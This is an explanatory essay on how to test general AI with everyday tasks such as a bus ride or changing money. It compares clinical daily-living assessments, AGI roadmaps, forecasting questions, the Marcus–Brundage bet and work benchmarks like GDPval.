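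### Adviser, phone or robot

A machine could do either errand by advising a traveller, by acting through a phone or by going in person as a robot.

| Version | Bus ride | Currency exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a traveller | Looks at the traveller's photos of signs and says where to go | Compares the boards and says which counter to use |
| Acting through a phone | Plans the route, buys the ticket and follows the phone's location | Changes money in a banking app or orders cash for collection |
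| Acting as a robot | Finds the stop, boards, pays, holds on and gets off | Queues, hands over the notes and counts the cash |

The advising version removes the physical work, but what remains can still be difficult. *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a LessWrong post, reports a trial of this version of the coffee test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken. Claude gave a person instructions, and made three mistakes that it could not recover from without human help. The post gives a rough guess that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, which works out at one failure for every 2.3 minutes of human work. It describes this as a very noisy estimate, and the result is weak evidence about current models. Because the person did the physical work, the mistakes must have come from seeing, planning or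 explaining.

A machine that gives directions can also get credit for the traveller's common sense. If the directions are to take the number 12 from outside the station, most adults will work out which side of the road to stand on without mentioning it. A fair trial needs a traveller who follows the directions exactly and does not fill in anything the machine leaves out.

A machine that acts through a phone needs to operate unfamiliar software, get past identity checks and avoid payments that it cannot reverse. The bus ride keeps most of its steps, although someone still has to carry the phone. The currency exchange changes much more, because a banking app has no clerk, no refused banknotes and no cash to count, but its rate may include a hidden fee. A machine that could change money perfectly in an app might still fail at a counter.

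In the robot version, the machine must also balance, grip objects and move through a crowd. Its success also depends on whether people accept it. A driver's refusal to let it board would not be evidence about its intelligence, so the testers would need the bus company's consent, just as they would need the householder's for the coffee test.

A robot that fails may have planned badly or may only have dropped its ticket. Testing the same machine on the advising version in the same city would help show which happened. The robot version is not strictly the hardest of the three, though, because a robot could reach the address by copying other passengers and still be unable to explain the route.

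### What phones leave of the task

In many cities passengers now pay by tapping a bank card or phone, so a visitor does not need coins and may never learn the fare. A map app picks the route and shows when the bus has passed the stop, and another app translates the signs. The traveller still has to find the stop in the street, work out whether to tap again when getting off, and notice when the map app is wrong, perhaps because of a diversion.

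Where every shop takes cards, a visitor may not need to exchange cash, but often still has to consider exchange rates when paying. Card terminals in many countries offer to charge visitors in their home currency, usually at a poor rate, and the visitor has to decide whether to accept.

Letting the human and the AI use the same phone apps is fairer than banning phones. Many adults have had little practice at travelling without a phone, so a ban would lower the human pass mark, and it would barely affect a language model that can translate the signs itself. If apps are allowed, though, much of the credit for a successful ride will belong to the map app's developers. A test could check what the traveller can do without apps by letting the phone's battery run out halfway through the journey, as sometimes happens to real travellers.

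Psychologists have already had to update everyday tasks in the Multiple Errands Test, which sends people with brain injuries and other conditions to do errands in real shops and hospitals. Many versions include posting something. When Antoniak, Clores and colleagues (2019) adapted the test for department stores in *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, the experts they consulted pointed out that many stores have no postal counter and that people post things much less often than in 1991, when the test was new. The researchers replaced posting with returning an item to customer service, which they judged to have a similar number of steps and similar mental demands. They also replaced buying a stamp with buying a toothbrush. Anyone who updated a list of tasks for machines in this way would also have to check that each new task was about as hard for machines as the old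 one, since tasks that are equally hard for people might differ greatly in difficulty for a robot.

### How clinicians test everyday skills

Clinicians use tasks like these to find out how much help someone needs to live independently. *Assessment of Older People* (Lawton and Brody, 1969) presents one of the best-known scales, which gives one point for each of eight activities: using the telephone, shopping, preparing food, housekeeping, laundry, transport, taking medication and handling money. Lawton and Brody left food preparation, housekeeping and laundry out of the men's scale because they did not fit the pattern of men's scores. Merck Manuals' *Lawton Instrumental Activities of Daily Living Scale* still gives a maximum of eight for women and five for men.

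The points are easy to earn. People get the transport point if they drive or travel alone by bus, but also if they order their own taxis or ride a bus with someone beside them. They get the money point if they manage daily purchases, even if they need help with banking. Someone could therefore get full marks without being able to do either errand in this section. No one has to watch the person do the activities, either. In the original study, a social worker rated each older person using the best source available, such as the person, their family or the staff of an institution.

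To check that raters agreed, Lawton and Brody had two social workers rate the same 12 people from the same interviews. The two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but Lawton and Brody admitted that they had not tested reliability extensively. They also compared the scale with four other measures in a sample of 180 applicants to a home for the aged, though few applicants had taken all five. The scale's correlations were 0.61 with basic self-care such as dressing and eating, 0.48 with a short test of memory and orientation, 0.40 with a doctor's rating of physical health, and 0.36 with ratings of behaviour and adjustment. Lawton and Brody took these moderate correlations as evidence that the measures all concern competence but are not versions of the same thing. However, the same social worker often supplied several of the ratings, which may have raised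 some of the correlations.

The UCSD Performance-Based Skills Assessment, which researchers developed for people with schizophrenia who live in the community, uses role-play instead of reports. According to *A process-oriented functional capacity assessment*, people who take the current version count change, describe how they would pay a made-up utility bill, and use an unplugged telephone to reschedule a medical appointment. For the transport task they read a bus route and plan a trip. Other tasks cover planning a day at a theme park, shopping from a mock pantry and organising a day's medication. *Performance-based instrument to assess functional capacity in community-dwelling older adults* reports that researchers have adapted the assessment to eight languages and used it in 17 countries, and that its scores are consistent with those of two established tests of daily functioning and dementia.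 Nobody boards a bus in the transport task, so it is close to the advising version of the bus ride, and a language model that could read a timetable might do well on it.

In the Multiple Errands Test, people do go out and run the errands. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes the three patients who led to the test, all with injuries to the front of the brain. They scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, but had severe difficulty carrying out several simple, open-ended tasks over 15 to 30 minutes, and typically spent too long on one of them. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something in front of them prompted it. A passenger needs to be able to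 bring back an intention unprompted to get off at the right stop.

Antoniak and colleagues' department-store version has twelve tasks and nine rules. Participants carry the list on a clipboard, along with a phone and a ten-dollar bill. They have to buy certain items, collect information and meet the examiner at a set time. If they ask for help, the examiner always replies "I'll leave that up to you" or "Do your best." Examiners count the tasks that participants omit or only partly complete and the rules they break, so a higher score is worse. The same method would suit a bus test, because it would distinguish a machine that arrives on time without paying from one that never arrives.

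Two examiners followed 14 healthy adults around a store in Toronto, and the examiners' scores agreed almost perfectly on everything except how often participants used strategies. Evidence also suggests that the errands measure something that intelligence tests miss. *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* found that a simpler version of the test separated neurological patients from healthy people even after the researchers allowed for differences in IQ. The main drawbacks are practical. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* notes that such tests are slow and costly, need the consent of local businesses, and are hard to standardise across locations. Anyone who tests machines on real buses will have the same difficulties.

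### From patients to machines

These tests work because clinicians already know a great deal about the people who take them. A stroke patient has usually spent decades shopping, travelling and handling money, and the clinician wants to know what the person has lost. Most healthy adults would pass, so a failure is informative, while a pass mostly means that the clinician has found nothing wrong.

A retired teacher who can read a bus route and count change can probably also buy a train ticket or dispute a wrong bill. A machine without the teacher's everyday experience may have learned the first two tasks from thousands of similar exercises and still be unable to dispute the bill. Even in people, success on some tasks does not always predict success on others, as with the three patients who had good intelligence scores but could not organise a few errands.

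Lawton and Brody meant their list for older people, not adults in general. They wrote that normal adults perform such a diversity of tasks that measuring their competence is extremely complicated. They believed that biological and social pressures greatly reduce this diversity in old age, which made a short list practical. A list for testing general intelligence has to deal with the full range of adult tasks.

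A failed task can also mislead. *Autonomy, quality of care, life satisfaction, and depressive symptoms*, a study of care homes in Poland and Slovakia, notes that residents may not cook or shop because the home does it for them, so a low score need not mean that they can't. Similarly, a machine may fail to buy a bus ticket because nobody has given it a bank account. A machine may also make the same mistake as a patient but have a different fault from the one Shallice and Burgess described. If it forgets to meet the examiner, the instruction may no longer be in the text it can read, which may be much easier to fix.

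Interpreting a machine's score on one of these tests as clinicians interpret a patient's would require the kind of evidence that clinicians have collected for people. Researchers could give the test to many different machines, then give the same machines errands that are not on the test, and check whether those with the best scores also did best on the new errands.

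## Published lists and test batteries

The coffee test was one part of a plan to let rival AGI projects compare their results. Adams and eleven colleagues, who published the plan, complained that nearly every project that gave an AI a body had built its own incompatible one, so nobody could repeat anyone else's work. One exception was RoboCup, a football competition for robots, where some leagues make every team use the same commercial robot and change only its software. But football was too narrow to test general intelligence, so the group set out to describe a wider range of shared tasks.

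### The AGI roadmap

The group called its plan a roadmap. The goal is a machine with the full breadth of human abilities, one that could do most of the work people are paid for. The roadmap is a chart of child development with two axes. One follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages, from the infant who learns to grasp and crawl to the adolescent who can reason about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and from the tools of their culture. The group placed its test scenarios on this chart as milestones, with no fixed route between them.

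The group described eight characteristics of a suitable test, adapted from earlier work by John Laird and Robert Wray. The environment contains varied objects that interact and have internal structure. It is dynamic and open, so the machine cannot rely on a fixed library of objects and events. Patterns that matter to the task exist on several time scales, and other agents affect how well the machine does. The tasks can be complex, varied and new. The machine has complex but limited interactions with its surroundings, has limited computing power, and exists for a long time.

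A bus ride in a foreign city has most of these characteristics. The traffic changes from minute to minute and the timetable from weekday to weekend, and other passengers may help or get in the way. But a single ninety-minute trial would lack the last one, because the machine would never have to use on Friday what it learned on Monday. A judge could fix this by giving the same machine errands in the same city for a month.

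The group then listed fourteen areas of competency: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (moving and using tools), reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modelling oneself and others, building and creating, and working with quantities. Most have several parts, and reasoning, for example, includes induction, deduction and thinking about physical causes. The group admitted that the list was based on intuition, because cognitive science could not supply a complete one. They still thought it was useful, since people without such a list tend to choose tasks that suit the test environment they already have. They put the areas in no particular order because some AGI projects start with perception and movement and others with language and logic.

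A scenario combines an environment with a set of tasks and some assumptions about how the machine interacts with both. The paper refers to seven scenarios but describes only six. The seventh is probably the goal of doing most paid jobs, the final milestone on the chart.

In the video-game scenario, the machine has to learn a wide range of games from the picture, the sound and the score, including games its developers have never seen. The preschool scenario puts a robot or a virtual character in a room with areas for blocks, ball games and drama. In the reading scenario, the machine works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as children. In the scenario about stories and scenes, it watches a cartoon and retells it in words, or turns a written story into a film sequence. In the school scenario, a virtual student attends a real high-school class on a big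 screen. Staff may handle speech recognition and similar functions for it without the other students' knowledge. The sixth scenario is the coffee test.

To turn a competency into a task, the researcher picks a scenario and looks for something in it that would reveal the competency. Adams and colleagues give ten examples. One tests whether the machine understands other minds. Ben puts a ball in a red box while Sam is watching, then moves it to a blue box while Sam is out of the room, and the machine has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. Another tests a robot's sense of its own body. A teacher moves the robot into a pose, and the robot has to stand up normally and then return to the pose. In a memory test, the researcher asks a robot about moments when it received an unusually large or small reward, which it should remember much more accurately than moments chosen at random.

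The same method works for the currency exchange, where asking which column of the board applies would test the understanding of other minds.

The ten examples do not make a complete battery. Half come from the coffee test, and the ten together cover only seven of the fourteen areas, omitting areas such as planning, attention and emotion. The group's own rule requires the tasks for a scenario to cover every area and each task to have a measure of performance. Adams and colleagues also listed subjects that their scenarios might have neglected, including shopping in person and negotiation, both common in adults' daily lives.

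Adams and colleagues' main advice about choosing tasks is to prefer moderately broad task families to highly specific tasks, because families encourage developers to build more flexible systems. They suggest a few dozen related tasks in an environment from a fairly broad class, such as any preschool rather than one known in advance. They accept that such a test is much less well specified than a chess match, and that a developer could try to pass a long list of tasks with a bundle of separate programs.

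They also suggest a rough way to interpret partial success. If a machine did well on tasks covering 25 percent of the competency areas, its makers could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50 percent, across several scenarios, they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 percent they could say they were almost there.

With fourteen areas, a machine that reached 90 percent could lack at most one. If it lacked memory, it would be close to general intelligence by this rule but unable to remember where to get off the bus. The group says its list does not measure progress precisely. But a more precise measure would have the same problem if it counted the areas separately, because an ordinary errand needs several of them at once.

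### Measuring partial progress

Ben Goertzel, one of the twelve, had already published a reason to doubt such percentages. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) supposed that a human-level system needs ten components that work together. With only eight, the system would be badly impaired, and with six it might hardly be able to do anything. The numbers are only an illustration of their idea, which they call cognitive synergy, that most of the ability arrives with the last few components.

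Goertzel and Wigmore then add a stronger assumption, that for any given task someone could build a program that is much simpler than the unfinished general system and does the task better. They find this plausible because their own AGI project, OpenCog, had taught them that a component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. If they are right, a narrow program will win every test of intermediate progress, and scores will not show whether AGI is close or a project is failing. Their examples of tests that a narrow program might win include four of the roadmap's scenarios: coffee, stories, school reading and video games.

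This conclusion is convenient for people whose own project has few results to show. Goertzel and Wigmore deny wanting to avoid testing and say they would celebrate if anyone found a good measure. They also admit they have proved nothing. Still, if the assumption is correct, a funder cannot easily distinguish a project with eight good components from one that will never work.

The percentages in Adams and colleagues' roadmap measure what a machine can do, while Goertzel and Wigmore's synergy argument is about the parts inside it. A machine with eight of its ten parts might be competent in only two of the fourteen areas, and the last two parts might add the other twelve. The percentages would then be accurate at each stage, but nobody could use them to work out how much effort remained.

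Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, recognised the difficulty and described a similar one in a comment on the post. Psychologists can reliably detect that a patient with a brain injury has trouble planning. They find it much harder to tell which mental process the injury has damaged, because planning uses so many. Simpler tasks would help to isolate the process, but narrow AI programs are especially likely to solve them.

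On a mailing list, Russell Wallace suggested a compound test of many different tasks as the only fairly reliable way to measure progress. Goertzel answered that the ranking of systems would then depend on how much each task counted. This is true, but a machine that beat another on nearly all the tasks would rank higher under most weightings.

Goertzel and Wigmore thought it was easier to say what the finished system should be able to do. One of their examples is the robot college student test, in which a machine has to earn a university degree under the same assessment as a human student. An advantage of this test is that people with no interest in AI wrote the exams, but many ordinary adults have no degree. The Cognitive Decathlon, another proposal from the 2000s, was a set of separate behavioural tests meant as a more practical Turing test for systems with bodies.

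### Rohrer's criteria

Another approach is to decide what makes a good benchmark before choosing tasks. In the 2010 conference paper *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer proposed seven criteria.

Fitness means that success on the benchmark solves the right problem. Rohrer imagines a company that measures its employees' well-being by the number of reported injuries, so the simplest way to score well is for nobody to work.

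Breadth means that the benchmark requires a wide range of problem-solving, without special knowledge that the developers built in for each task. Rohrer prefers to keep the tasks broad and gradually raise the expected performance. Researchers are often tempted to narrow the tasks instead, because these produce eye-catching results and attract funding when they are narrow.

Specificity means the benchmark produces a number. A pass or fail, as in the Turing test, is not much help in comparing systems that are nowhere near passing. Rohrer suggests comparing machines with people of different ages, or even with other species. Range, a related criterion, means the benchmark gives meaningful results for both primitive systems and those that exceed human performance.

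The benchmark should also be cheap to run and simple enough to explain to someone with a high-school education. The last criterion, task focus, means the score depends only on how well the machine performs, not on the method its developers used or how closely it resembles a brain.

The bus ride does well on simplicity and task focus. It does badly on cost, because each trial takes up to ninety minutes on a real bus, and on range, because a machine that cannot find the station exit gets the same result as one that gets off a stop too late. Scoring each stage of the journey would help with range, and would also help with specificity by giving a numerical result.

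But if Goertzel and Wigmore are right, a benchmark with the range that Rohrer wants cannot also measure progress towards AGI. Only narrow programs would get middling scores, because an unfinished general system would score close to zero until it was nearly complete.

Rohrer also warns that a benchmark needs good data on how people perform. Rats occasionally do better than people at weighing risk against reward, so a machine could score above human level on a benchmark of reward maximisation by performing as well as a rat.

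Rohrer (2011), in *Accelerating progress in Artificial General Intelligence*, outlined two tests that meet most of the criteria. In the direction task, a human coach directs a machine to do something new in an unfamiliar environment. Rohrer called this task extremely broad but possibly idealistic. The AGI battery is a collection of more specific tasks, suited to the systems of the time, and might include a search-and-retrieve task. Rohrer said both tests needed further definition before anyone could use them.

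For the direction task, the definition would have to cover what the coach may say. The machine has to do almost all the thinking if the coach only tells it to go to the market and change some money, but very little if the coach describes every turn and every banknote.

### Tasks for forecasters

Forecasters' lists are usually more precise because people must be able to judge each task separately. In December 2016, AI Impacts published a list of 32 tasks, all from that year's survey of AI experts. Only three need a robot: folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets.

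The human standard varies by task. A machine has to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, and translate about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. To translate a newly discovered language, it has to match a team of human experts. One of the more everyday tasks is to provide phone banking as well as human operators do, without annoying customers more than they do. Performance on this task could be hard to judge because it includes many one-off requests, such as helping a customer order a replacement card.

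Some of the 32 tasks are now well within the reach of AI. The quicksort item asks for a few lines of Python, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes one coding agent that built a working 20,000-line web browser in three days under one person's direction. Another item is to routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society relays the company's account that an internal model produced the proof. Solving this problem is much harder than proving most published theorems, but the item also requires the machine to come up with the theorems itself, and people had posed this problem long before.

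### The two Metaculus bundles

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, each with four criteria that a single system must meet. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked the question with the easier set of criteria. *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, the 2022 post with eighteen definitions, gives the terms of both questions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* repeats the full rules of the harder one.

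| Bundle | Component | Threshold | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Turing test | A pass that would win the Loebner silver prize | Arguably met |
| Weak | Winograd schemas | 90 percent correct | Reportedly met |
| Weak | SAT mathematics | 75th percentile of students, reading images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score reportedly met, training limit doubtful |
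| Weak | *Montezuma's Revenge* | All 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play | Not met as of February |
| Strong | Turing test | Two hours with hostile judges, using text, images and audio | Not shown |
| Strong | Model car | A 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, assembled from human-readable instructions | Not shown |
| Strong | Multiple-choice exam | At least 75 percent in every subject and 90 percent on average | Probably within reach |
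| Strong | Programming | 90 percent of interview-level problems, counting only the first answer | Probably within reach |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if you change "big" to "small", "it" means the suitcase. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an old Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. It is hard for learning programs because the player rarely earns points.

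In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weak components as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game.

The count is generous. Three different models achieved these results, and the question requires a single model to achieve them all, although a newer model could probably repeat all three. Someone would also have to decide whether beating undergraduates and online volunteers in five-minute games, as GPT-4.5 did, is equivalent to winning the Loebner prize. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is hard to verify for any model trained on a large part of the internet.

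Mollick's count is also some evidence against Goertzel and Wigmore's stronger assumption that narrow programs would do better than unfinished general systems on any intermediate test. By his count, successive general-purpose language models passed one component after another, without anyone building a separate program for pronouns or school mathematics. The Atari game may fit their assumption better.

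Games have since become easier for general models. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), one forecaster's review of ten predictions from January, notes that in May Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish *Pokémon Red*, taking about 112,000 steps. The forecaster had also chosen a household task, organising a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, which includes finding a date, tracking replies and ordering enough food. The forecaster used AI models to do much of the scoring of the predictions.

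In the strong bundle, the written components look easiest. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which suggests that an exam with a 90 percent threshold is no longer a serious obstacle. The model car looks harder. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes Anthropic's trials with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks, and people using it took 181 minutes to finish them. In May 2026, Opus 4.7, working alone, did all but one of them in under ten minutes, failing only to reposition a ball effectively. This is rapid progress, but steering a robot dog does not require the fine handling needed to assemble a small model car.

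The rules of the strong bundle, as Manifold gives them, also require the system to be "unified" enough to explain its exam answers or report on its progress with the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of specialised systems joined together. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Greg Brockman's announcement of the AGI era in September would not count as a developers' statement because it cited no criteria.

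Both questions were still open in October 2026. The median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the weak bundle and November 2030 for the strong one, with a range for the strong bundle from March 2028 to October 2036. These dates partly reflect whether forecasters expect anyone to run the tests. A company gains little by having its model explore 24 rooms of an old video game under conditions set by a forecasting site, even if the model could do so easily.

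### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The bet that Marcus and Brundage made in December 2024, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, can be judged even if nobody has attempted the tasks. The judges have to decide whether a task is feasible with modest resources, perhaps a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

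Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two of Marcus's earlier lists and left out those that involved physical action, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. They did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They describe four tasks as ones you might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do:

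1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read new novels and answer questions about plot, character and motivation that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of the length and quality found in the *New York Times*, without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world.
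5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, also with little or no help.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, again with little or no help.
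10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. A later clarification sets this at 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Only six are ordinary or expert tasks, so a machine that did all six would still need two feats that hardly any human could manage. One reader objected that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks require much more than general intelligence, the same fault the LessWrong contributor had found in most AGI tests in 2022. But Marcus and Brundage said only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that a general system had to achieve them.

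The loser donates to a charity of the winner's choice, $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus loses. On money alone, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. According to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an early group of 54 forecasters gave him a 17 percent chance of winning.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of that year's forecasts, judged that by the end of 2025 AI could perhaps do the reading task, but could not do four of the ten tasks. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

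The evidence for the video-game task is now quite strong. ARC Prize's newest puzzles put a system in an unfamiliar environment with no instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal. AGI Society notes that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. Some of this ability is still expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the run with the standard setup at $26,000. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra finished the commercial puzzle game for only $571. But *Portal* came out in 2007, and players have posted many solutions online, so its puzzles are hardly new. A better test would be a new game on the day of its release.

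The browser that Willison describes has twice as many lines as the coding task requires, and the agent wrote it without the ready-made packages programmers usually rely on. This shows that AI can write that much code, but not that the code is free of bugs or that an agent could do this reliably for a non-programmer.

OpenAI disclosed the Navier–Stokes solution within days of Marcus's assessment, and it is relevant to two more tasks. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the judges might well decide that solving such a famous problem is a discovery of that calibre. The last task on the list is to convert proofs into a computer-checkable form. Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof, but the clarification requires it for twenty different papers. A different model produced the solution, so the judges will also have to decide how far achievements by separate systems can count together.

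### How the lists compare

| List | Who chose the tasks | Number of tasks | Body needed? | Pass rule | Run as a whole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI roadmap | Twelve researchers, after a workshop | Ten examples, a few dozen intended | In some scenarios | None, only rough percentages | Proposal only |
| AGI battery | One researcher | One described | Yes | None set | Proposal only |
| 2016 survey tasks | Researchers, who also asked readers for ideas | 32 | For three tasks | Separate for each task | Used only for forecasts |
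| Weak bundle | A Metaculus user | Four | No | All four | No, still open |
| Strong bundle | A Metaculus user | Four | For the model car | All four, by one unified system | No, still open |
| Ten-task bet | The two bettors, from earlier lists by one of them | Ten | No | Eight of ten | Judges to decide after 2027 |

The lists with clear pass rules contain few everyday tasks. Of their tasks, watching a film and following the plot is probably the closest to what most adults do in an ordinary week. The coffee test is much closer to a household chore, but the roadmap that includes it has no rule for how many tasks a machine must pass.

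The lists also differ in how much anyone knows about human performance. The SAT threshold compares the machine with students who took the exam in the same year, and people score above 90 percent on the Winograd schemas. For the model car task, the only information is a statement in the rules that "at least some humans" can do it. None of the lists came with results from a group of ordinary adults who had attempted every task.

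## Which tasks should count

A list of tasks supports a claim about human tasks in general only if it fairly represents them. Pollsters who predict an election from a thousand interviews have the same problem, so they have to decide who counts as a likely voter, then choose people in a way that does not favour one party. A test designer likewise has to state a population of tasks, meaning all the tasks that the claim covers, and draw the list from it. "Everything adults do" is too vague because nobody has a record of it to draw from.

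The main candidates are paid work, the activities that fill people's time, the chores they would like a machine to do, and whatever tasks a test's designers happen to think of.

### Paid work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which scores a machine by the fraction of ordinary human jobs it can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the proposal and notes that one of the sample jobs, housekeeping cleaner, already includes the coffee test. Nilsson's *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) lists 22 jobs, from dishwasher to geographer, out of more than 1,500 on an American job site. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, calls the employment test even more demanding than earning a university degree.

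Employers, not AI researchers, decided which tasks belong in this population, which is an advantage. Governments also record these tasks. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes 923 occupations with 18,796 task requirements, according to *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025). Testing thousands of tasks would cost too much, so that study grouped them by the skills that many occupations share and created tasks for each skill.

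Nilsson's fraction depends on how the list divides up work. Dishwashers and geographers count equally, although far more people wash dishes for a living. The official lists also differ in length, from more than 1,000 occupational titles in O\*NET to more than 1,500 categories in the international classification and about 3,000 occupations in the European one, according to Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*. A machine that could only write software would score higher on a list that split programming into twenty occupations than on one with a single entry for it.

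The best-known attempt to sample paid work is OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector, it takes the occupations with the highest total wages, counting only those in which at least 60 percent of the work is digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task requires a finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and takes an expert about seven hours on average.

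Other professionals score a machine by comparing its work with the expert's without knowing which is which. On a public set of 220 tasks, the best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 the following year. OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out, although the company's definition of AGI refers to economic work.

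These scores cover only part of paid work. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual labour, communication with other people, and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data or proprietary software. The requests also include all the context the model needs, which employers rarely provide. In one experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length on average, so the model had to work out where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests.

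Even so, GDPval covers more kinds of work than most benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to O\*NET's categories. GDPval covered 47.8 percent of the areas of work and 58.5 percent of the skills, and no other benchmark covered more of either. All 43 together covered only 56.5 percent of the areas. These figures are generous, because a benchmark counts as covering a category if even one of its tasks falls in it.

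### How people spend their time

Much of what adults do earns no money. Time-use surveys record it by asking large numbers of people how they spend their days, including time spent on cooking, childcare, travel and rest. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined an American, a European and a multinational survey to find 540 activities for a household-robot benchmark.

Such surveys can be used to weight each activity by the share of the day it takes, which can give odd results. Suppose someone rides a bus for 40 minutes a day and changes money for ten minutes a year. Riding the bus takes about 4 percent of their waking time, and changing money takes about one waking minute in 35,000. A test that picked waking minutes at random would often include watching television but almost never include changing money or calling an ambulance.

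Li and colleagues noticed that the surveys concentrate on frequent activities that take a significant amount of time, and so miss others that are essential. To fill this gap, they added article titles from WikiHow, a website with more than 180,000 how-to guides. WikiHow probably has the opposite bias, towards unusual problems, because people seldom look up how to do something they do every day.

The categories are also too broad to serve as tasks. An hour that a survey records as bus travel could be a commuter's usual ride home or a visitor's first attempt to cross Seoul, and only the visitor's ride would be much of a test.

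### What people want done

Li and colleagues used these sources only to collect candidates. They then asked 1,461 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs, to rate from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do each activity. Each of 2,090 activities received 50 ratings. The averages ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, with tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor at the top and games near the bottom. The benchmark consists of the 909 highest-rated activities and 91 from an earlier version.

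This is a sensible way to decide what household robots should do, but it is less suited to testing general intelligence. People want to keep doing the activities they enjoy, and some of these, such as learning a new board game with friends, may take more intelligence than scrubbing a floor. Before the vote, the researchers had also removed activities that their simulator could not handle, including reading a book, anything that takes more than a day, and anything that involves live animals or other people, such as asking for a raise. The vote therefore could not show how much people wanted help with tasks that require understanding someone else.

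*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to paid work. It uses a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. Its 130 tasks, which cover 35 occupations, are based on the duties with high ratings. Reporters, for example, most wanted help with checking facts against reference material, so one JobBench task requires the machine to compare water-quality records from several years with official guidance. The corresponding GDPval task is to edit an article from a packet of sources that someone has already assembled.

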